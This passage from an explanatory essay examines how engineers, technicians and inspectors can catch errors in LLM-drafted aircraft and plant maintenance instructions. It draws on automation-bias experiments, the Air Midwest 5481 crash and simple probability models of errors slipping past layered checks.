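The designs can also work together. An LLM could arrange the steps of a long job, software could insert each torque value directly from the approved page, and an engineer could then review the order and any added steps. D'Souza and colleagues' system comes close to this, but it relies on a prompt to make the LLM repeat the torque exactly, and they admit that a model can fail to follow a prompt. A fixed rule that compares each number in the finished sentence with the stored value would be simple to add.

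### When drafts arrive faster than people can read them

An engineer can catch a wrong variant and judge a step that no manual contains, but only with enough time. D'Souza and colleagues' system needed 20 to 35 seconds to produce its six-step manual. At that speed, one laptop could produce more than 800 such manuals in an eight-hour shift, while a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each could read 48.

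Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, argue that the speed of checking will limit the speed of AI-assisted engineering. They write about designing chemical plants, not repairing them, and offer no measurements. Demeyer also founded a company that sells software for this work. Their reasoning still applies to repairs, because an LLM that drafts faster doesn't speed up the person who has to read the drafts.

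If nuclear plants achieve the forecast savings, there could be little time for review. Under Al Rashdan and colleagues' estimate, each reactor unit would have about $70,000 a year left for planning, enough to pay for about 700 hours at an assumed $100 an hour. Spread over 5,000 work packages, that is a little over eight minutes each for all the planning work that people still do. A plant that wanted proper reviews would have to give up part of the saving.

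Schweidtmann and Demeyer propose reducing reviewers' work by automating the checks that have definite answers. Software would confirm that files have the right format, that a valve on one drawing also appears in the other records, and that the design obeys physical and safety limits. Each value would also link to its source, so that when the source changes, reviewers can see which later documents are affected. For repair instructions, similar software could confirm that each part number exists, that the manual revision is current, and that a hold point in the last package for the same valve is still in the new one.

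This would leave engineers more time for questions that rules can't settle, such as whether an extra wiring test makes sense. Schweidtmann and Demeyer also want each proposed change to list which checks ran and which did not. The list helps only if the reviewer treats the missing checks as work still to do. Given what experiments have found about automation bias, a busy engineer could just as easily see a long list of passed checks and approve the draft.

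They are sceptical of handing the remaining review to another AI agent. An agent built on the same model as the one that wrote the draft is not truly independent, so they would treat its findings as evidence for a human reviewer to consider. They expect agents to take over more checks over time, but only where evidence shows that the agents do at least as well as the checks they replace. Nobody has published that evidence for repair instructions.

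The supply of reviewers may also shrink. Schweidtmann and Demeyer point out that junior engineers learn much of their craft from routine checking and data transfer, which agents would take over. A company that automates this work may save money for years before it runs short of people who can judge whether a draft is sound.

Until the automatic checks are good enough, a company can limit the number of drafts to what its engineers can read properly. It can also sort drafts by the harm an error could do, so that instructions for a flight control get a full review and those for a reading lamp get a short one. It should base the sorting on its safety classification of the equipment. If the LLM that writes the drafts also decides which ones need a full review, it could misunderstand a job and, for the same reason, both write a wrong step and assign the draft a short review.

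## Checks during and after the work

Some wrong instructions will get past the software and the engineers. The technician can still reject them, and an inspector may find the resulting fault before the equipment goes back into use. Most research on helping people reject wrong advice has used students, pilots or people doing desk work, so it is only a rough guide to what would work in maintenance work.

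### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that users have to think before they accept an answer. An AI assistant might hide its diagnosis until technicians have entered their own, or prompt them to explain why the diagnosis could be wrong. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt people deliberately.

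*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others. People who had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong over-relied on the AI system less often than people who only saw explanations. However, the most effective designs were often the ones people found frustrating and cumbersome.

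Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment is closer to repair work because the AI system presented a plan listing the steps it proposed to take. The 214 participants used it for writing tasks. Before they could review the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. But participants found the what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its technicians might pick the less effective one.

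For the fuel pump, the screen could display a question about which engine variant the answer assumes. A technician who then checked the engine's data plate could find the error without knowing either torque value. Nobody in the writing experiment was asked a question like that, though, and forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative design in AI conversations, cites a study of 373 people who used AI advice to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce their bias towards the advice, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

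Deciding before seeing the AI system's answer suits some maintenance tasks better than others. A technician can easily write down whether he suspects the transducer or the wiring before he sees the AI system's diagnosis, and a planner can list the hold points he expects before he opens a draft work package. But a technician who doesn't know a torque value would have to look it up in the manual, and then he would no longer need the AI system's answer.

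### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without help. The students who judged hydraulic parts still had to read the graphs to check the aid's reasoning, which may be why seeing it did not clearly help them.

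A developer could therefore help more by shortening the check than by adding a paragraph of reasoning. The tablet could display the page's effectivity beside the aircraft's serial number and engine variant, so that the technician could compare them at a glance.

A confidence score is useful only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. In the fuel pump example, the LLM could correctly report high confidence that page 412 gives 225 inch-pounds. The score would reflect how well it had read the page, but the technician might think it meant the value was right for his aircraft. A message that the system had not confirmed the engine variant would be much more useful to him.

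### Training with an aid that fails

Bahner and colleagues trained one group with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and only warned the other group that the aid might fail. When the aid later missed a fault for the first time, 18 per cent of the first group missed it too, compared with 80 per cent of the second. At the next missed fault, the rates were 18 and 22 per cent. The second group had learned about as much from a single failure as the first had from training, but most of them had already overlooked a fault by then, which could do far more harm in aircraft maintenance than in an experiment.

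The benefit did not extend to the wrong diagnosis at the end, which 74 per cent of all participants followed. Those who caught it had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who didn't. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by the same group, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no warning. A course on an AI assistant would therefore need examples of each kind of failure, including missing warnings and values for the wrong variant. Preparing these examples and keeping them realistic accounts for most of the cost.

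Telling people about automation bias is cheaper and may also help. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 144 students in a simple flight simulation. An aid gave the students directions, six of which were wrong. Their other instruments contradicted the wrong directions, and the students knew that those instruments were always right.

| What the students were told | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 |
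|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check it, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Only the explanation clearly reduced these errors. The difference between "could" and "must" might be due to chance, and displaying the word "Verify" with every direction had no effect. Printing "always consult the manual" under each answer, as some suppliers do, is therefore unlikely to help much. None of the three versions helped students notice events that the aid had failed to announce.

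Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, because the best-trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directions. The students took the test straight after training, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for months.

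### Accountability and a second person

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether pilots would check automation more if they knew they would have to answer for their decisions. In simulated flights that included automation failures, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them.

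That second finding is a correlation, so careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Similarly, Skitka's students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors. Another signature box would be easy to add but would probably achieve little, because technicians already sign for their work. Heavier penalties could make people less willing to report a mistake.

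Adding a second person was no more successful. Skitka's experiment compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch for problems and worked through multiplication sums. The pairs followed as many wrong directions and missed as many unannounced events as the solo students. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports the same result, but it is probably the journal report of this experiment, so it should not count as a replication.

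Two independent checks should have caught more errors than this. On average, students followed 54 per cent of the wrong directions. If two people had each erred at that rate independently, and either could have stopped the action, only about 29 per cent would have got past both. But the pairs watched the same screen at the same time, and each may have left some of the checking to the other. Skitka cites research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a watching task as people working alone.

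The result applies best to two technicians reading from one tablet, and less well to an inspector who arrives later with his own copy of the manual.

None of these experiments tested maintenance technicians, though some of the safeguards resemble normal practice.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Nearest equivalent in maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first or questioning the answer | Time on every job, and annoyance | Checklists |
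| Explanations | Reading time | The hydraulic test, which used students |
| Practice with failures | Course time and realistic examples | On-the-job training, which need not include failures of an aid |
| Accountability | Little money, but possibly fewer reports of mistakes | Signatures and personal certificates |
| Second person | Another person's working time | Independent inspection, usually after the work |

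### Checking the equipment

Maintenance also includes checks on the equipment itself, which can catch a wrong step whether it came from an AI system, a manual or the technician's memory.

In a functional test, a mechanic operates the equipment and compares the result with a stated limit. After the anti-skid repair, for example, the mechanic could expose crossed wires by turning the left wheel and checking that the signal arrives on the left channel. But running the engine and looking for leaks after the fuel pump job would probably miss the overtightened bolts, because they could hold for months before one failed.

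Even an independent inspection can miss an overtightened bolt. Suppose the inspector sets an ordinary click-type torque wrench to the correct 160 inch-pounds and tries a bolt that the technician tightened to 225. The wrench will click without moving the bolt, just as it would if the bolt were correctly tightened, so this test can only find bolts that are too loose.

At a hold point, the inspector could check the wrench setting before the technician tightened anything. He would have to look up the manual's value of 160 himself, because the wrench and the tablet would both show 225. Waiting for an inspector also delays the job, so hold points make the most sense for steps where a mistake could be serious and would be hard to see afterwards.

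### Air Midwest Flight 5481

On 8 January 2003, a Beechcraft 1900D, a 19-seat airliner, crashed shortly after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. In *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, traced the loss of control to two problems. The aircraft was loaded too far towards the tail, and its elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, could move only about half as far down as they should.

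Two nights earlier, a mechanic had found that the elevator cables were too slack. He had adjusted flight controls on another type of aircraft but never on this one, and the inspector on duty was training him. The manual had no separate procedure for correcting the tension, so he should have followed the whole procedure for setting up the elevator controls. Instead, he and the inspector discussed which parts to leave out, and he skipped nine steps that applied.

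One of the nine, a calibration for the flight data recorder, would probably have exposed the fault because it required the elevator to be 14 degrees down, which the elevator could no longer reach. The mechanic thought the calibration was unnecessary. The inspector thought the aircraft had no recorder, although it was easy to see in the forward cargo compartment.

The inspector left to do other work and came back to inspect the result. He moved the elevator by hand with a measuring board attached and judged its travel to be within limits, but the NTSB found that it could not have been. The mechanic also moved the controls from the cockpit, but nobody stood at the tail to watch, and both men stamped the record.

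The inspection formally counted as independent. US rules prohibited people from inspecting their own work, but did not explicitly prohibit an inspector from checking a task on which he had trained the mechanic. The FAA later investigated the inspector's actions and found no violation.

The inspector's second look added little because he already shared the mechanic's assumption. He believed that the manufacturer did not intend mechanics to follow the entire procedure, and said they had not done so for earlier tension adjustments either. The NTSB recommended that inspectors not perform required inspections of tasks on which they had trained the mechanic.

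The aircraft made nine flights with the fault after the maintenance, and nobody reported anything unusual. Three pilots later tried the controls of a parked test aircraft set up the same way and noticed no difference. On the tenth flight, the load was much further back, and the crew needed more downward elevator than they had.

A proper functional test would have needed two people, one to push and pull the control wheel as far as it would go and another to measure the elevator at the tail. The manufacturer added a check of the elevator's full travel to the manual the following month.

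An AI-generated summary could create the same shared assumption without any discussion. If the technician and inspector both worked from a summary that left out the recorder calibration, neither would know they had skipped a step.

The inspector also has to know what the technician touched. In October 2003, a mechanic for another airline, CommutAir, removed the wheel that adjusts the elevator trim on a Beechcraft 1900D so that he could reach a different part. He reinstalled the wheel out of alignment. He did not test the trim system, and neither did the inspector, who did not know the job had involved it. The pilots abandoned the take-off and nobody was hurt. The installation instructions the mechanic used did not explain how to reach the part. An AI assistant could supply the missing steps, but if it told the technician to remove the trim wheel, the job record would need to include that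 removal.

### Counting the errors that escape

Several checks together can work very well, but only if they miss different errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 1,000 instructions, 20 of which are wrong. Software checks the instructions first, then the technician, then an inspector.

| Check | Share of remaining errors missed | Wrong instructions left |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | 20 |
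| Software | 30% | 6 |
| Technician | 40% | 2.4 |
| Inspector who works from the manual | 20% | 0.48 |
| Inspector who reads the same AI text instead | 80% | 1.92 |

If the inspector works from the manual, about 0.5 wrong instructions per 1,000 go undetected. If he reads the AI text instead, about 1.9 do, four times as many. To make up for this, the software would have to miss only 7.5 per cent of errors instead of 30 per cent.

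In general, the expected number that escape is

E = N × P(W) × P(S | W) × P(T | W, S) × P(I | W, S, T)

where N is the number of instructions and W means that an instruction is wrong. S, T and I mean that the software, the technician and the inspector miss the error. The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that the inspector misses an error that has already got past both the software and the technician.

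A company can get this badly wrong if it measures each check separately on a mixture of errors. Suppose 16 of 20 errors are easy to spot, such as impossible steps, and 4 are well hidden, such as torque values for the wrong engine.

| Check | Easy errors missed | Hidden errors missed | All 20 errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12.5% | 100% | 30% |
| Technician | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Inspector | 5% | 80% | 20% |

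The rates in the last column are the same as before, so multiplying them again predicts that about 0.5 errors escape. But the three checks mostly catch the same easy errors. All 4 hidden errors reach the inspector, who misses 3.2 of them. Almost no easy errors get through, so the real total is about 3.2, nearly seven times the prediction.

### The competence shadow

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) makes a related argument about safety analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could cause harm. He argues that an AI-generated list narrows what the reviewing engineer thinks of. The engineer mainly considers the kinds of failure on the list, spends most of his effort checking those, and doubts any other hazards he finds. Managers who see a list produced in minutes may also allow less time for the review.

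Siddique puts an illustrative number on each effect. The reviewer considers 80 per cent of the possible failures, keeps 30 per cent of his effort for finding new hazards, retains 70 per cent of those he finds, and has 60 per cent of the usual time. Multiplied together, these leave about 10 per cent of his normal ability to find what the AI system missed. With one reviewer, the share of hazards that the two find together is

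Q = a + (1 − a) × s × h

where a is the share that the AI system finds, h is the share that the engineer would find alone and s is the 10 per cent. If a is 65 per cent and h is 85 per cent, Q is only 68 per cent. The engineer would have done better without the AI system.

This is another form of the conditional probability from the repair example. The engineer misses 15 per cent of hazards when working alone, but after reading the AI system's list, he misses about 91 per cent of the hazards it left out.

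Siddique calculates that the result rises to 90 per cent if the engineer writes his list first and the AI system then looks for gaps. A planner could do this by drafting a work package and then asking the AI system what he had forgotten. Siddique says time pressure also affects the engineer's first draft, but leaves it out of this calculation. With the same cut to 60 per cent, the figure falls from 90 to 67 per cent, slightly worse than reviewing the AI system's list. A company that changed the order of work but also shortened the schedule might therefore gain nothing.

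Another of his comparisons is uneven because the 88 per cent for independent work comes from three engineers and an AI system, while the 68 per cent comes from a single reviewer. Under his formula, three reviewers who had all read the AI system's list would reach about 73 per cent. Three independent engineers without any AI system would reach almost 88 per cent, so the AI system adds very little to that result.

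Siddique also states that an AI system must find at least 74 per cent of hazards before a reviewer who starts from its list does as well as an engineer working alone. His own formula gives 84 per cent, so reviewing AI drafts looks even less attractive than he suggests.

The model's assumptions raise more basic doubts. Siddique says that nobody has measured the four effects in safety engineering. The model multiplies them as if they were independent, but time pressure may itself make a reviewer look for fewer new hazards, in which case the model counts the same loss twice. It also assumes that reviewers keep every correct item on the AI system's list, and it doesn't account for wrong entries. It therefore applies better to a missing warning or hold point than to a wrong torque value.

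Siddique concludes that companies should qualify the whole way of working, not only the tool. The Air Midwest case supports that conclusion better than his numbers do. The inspector could have found the fault by testing the elevator properly, but the way he and the mechanic divided the work gave him little reason to look for it.

### Learning from finished work

To trace wrong instructions, a company should log the technician's question for each job, the exact text of the answer, the retrieved pages with their revisions, and the software version. The log should also record what the technician changed and what the inspector found. If it includes the aircraft's serial number, staff can trace a part that fails months later back to the instruction and find every other aircraft on which technicians followed the same faulty answer.

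US airlines already have to run a "continuing analysis and surveillance system" to find and correct weaknesses in their maintenance programmes. The NTSB suspected that some of these systems were inadequate. Air Midwest's system should have detected that mechanics regularly skipped parts of the elevator procedure.

Signed records would not have been enough to reveal this. Air Midwest's training records listed the mechanic as trained to adjust the cables for three sets of flight controls, but he had been trained on only one. The foreman's records showed him learning four checks in one day, although each normally took a whole shift. Memory is also unreliable. The pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues tended to remember seeing signs they had expected but that were not there. Software that automatically saves the AI system's text avoids both problems, though it can't prove that anyone read the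 text carefully.

Technicians' changes to the AI-generated instructions are useful but hard to interpret. If technicians rarely change anything, the AI system may be very accurate, or they may have stopped reading the instructions. To find out which, an engineer can compare a random sample of instructions, including ones that nobody changed, with the full source.

Waiting for defects is a much slower way to learn. Suppose a quarter of the wrong instructions that inspectors miss lead to a defect reported within a year. In the earlier example, the inspector who reads the AI text misses 1.9 errors per 1,000 instructions, which would produce an average of about 0.5 reports. The company would have a 62 per cent chance of receiving no reports, and might conclude that its inspections were working well.

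A company can get an answer sooner by planting known errors in training, for example on a spare engine. Doing this in live work would be dangerous. If the planted errors were as hard to spot as those in the first example, the technician would miss 40 per cent, and an inspector who read the same AI text would miss 80 per cent of those, so about a third would end up on an aircraft. Even with the inspector who works from the manual, 8 per cent would. The company could plan to remove each error before release, but that check could also fail.

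Technicians on a course may expect errors and look harder for them, so the results will probably be better than in normal work. Small tests are also imprecise. If technicians catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 45 to 74 per cent. The company should also report each kind of error separately. If technicians catch 29 of 30 steps in the wrong order but only 1 of 20 wrong torque values, the overall rate of 60 per cent hides how rarely they catch wrong torque values.
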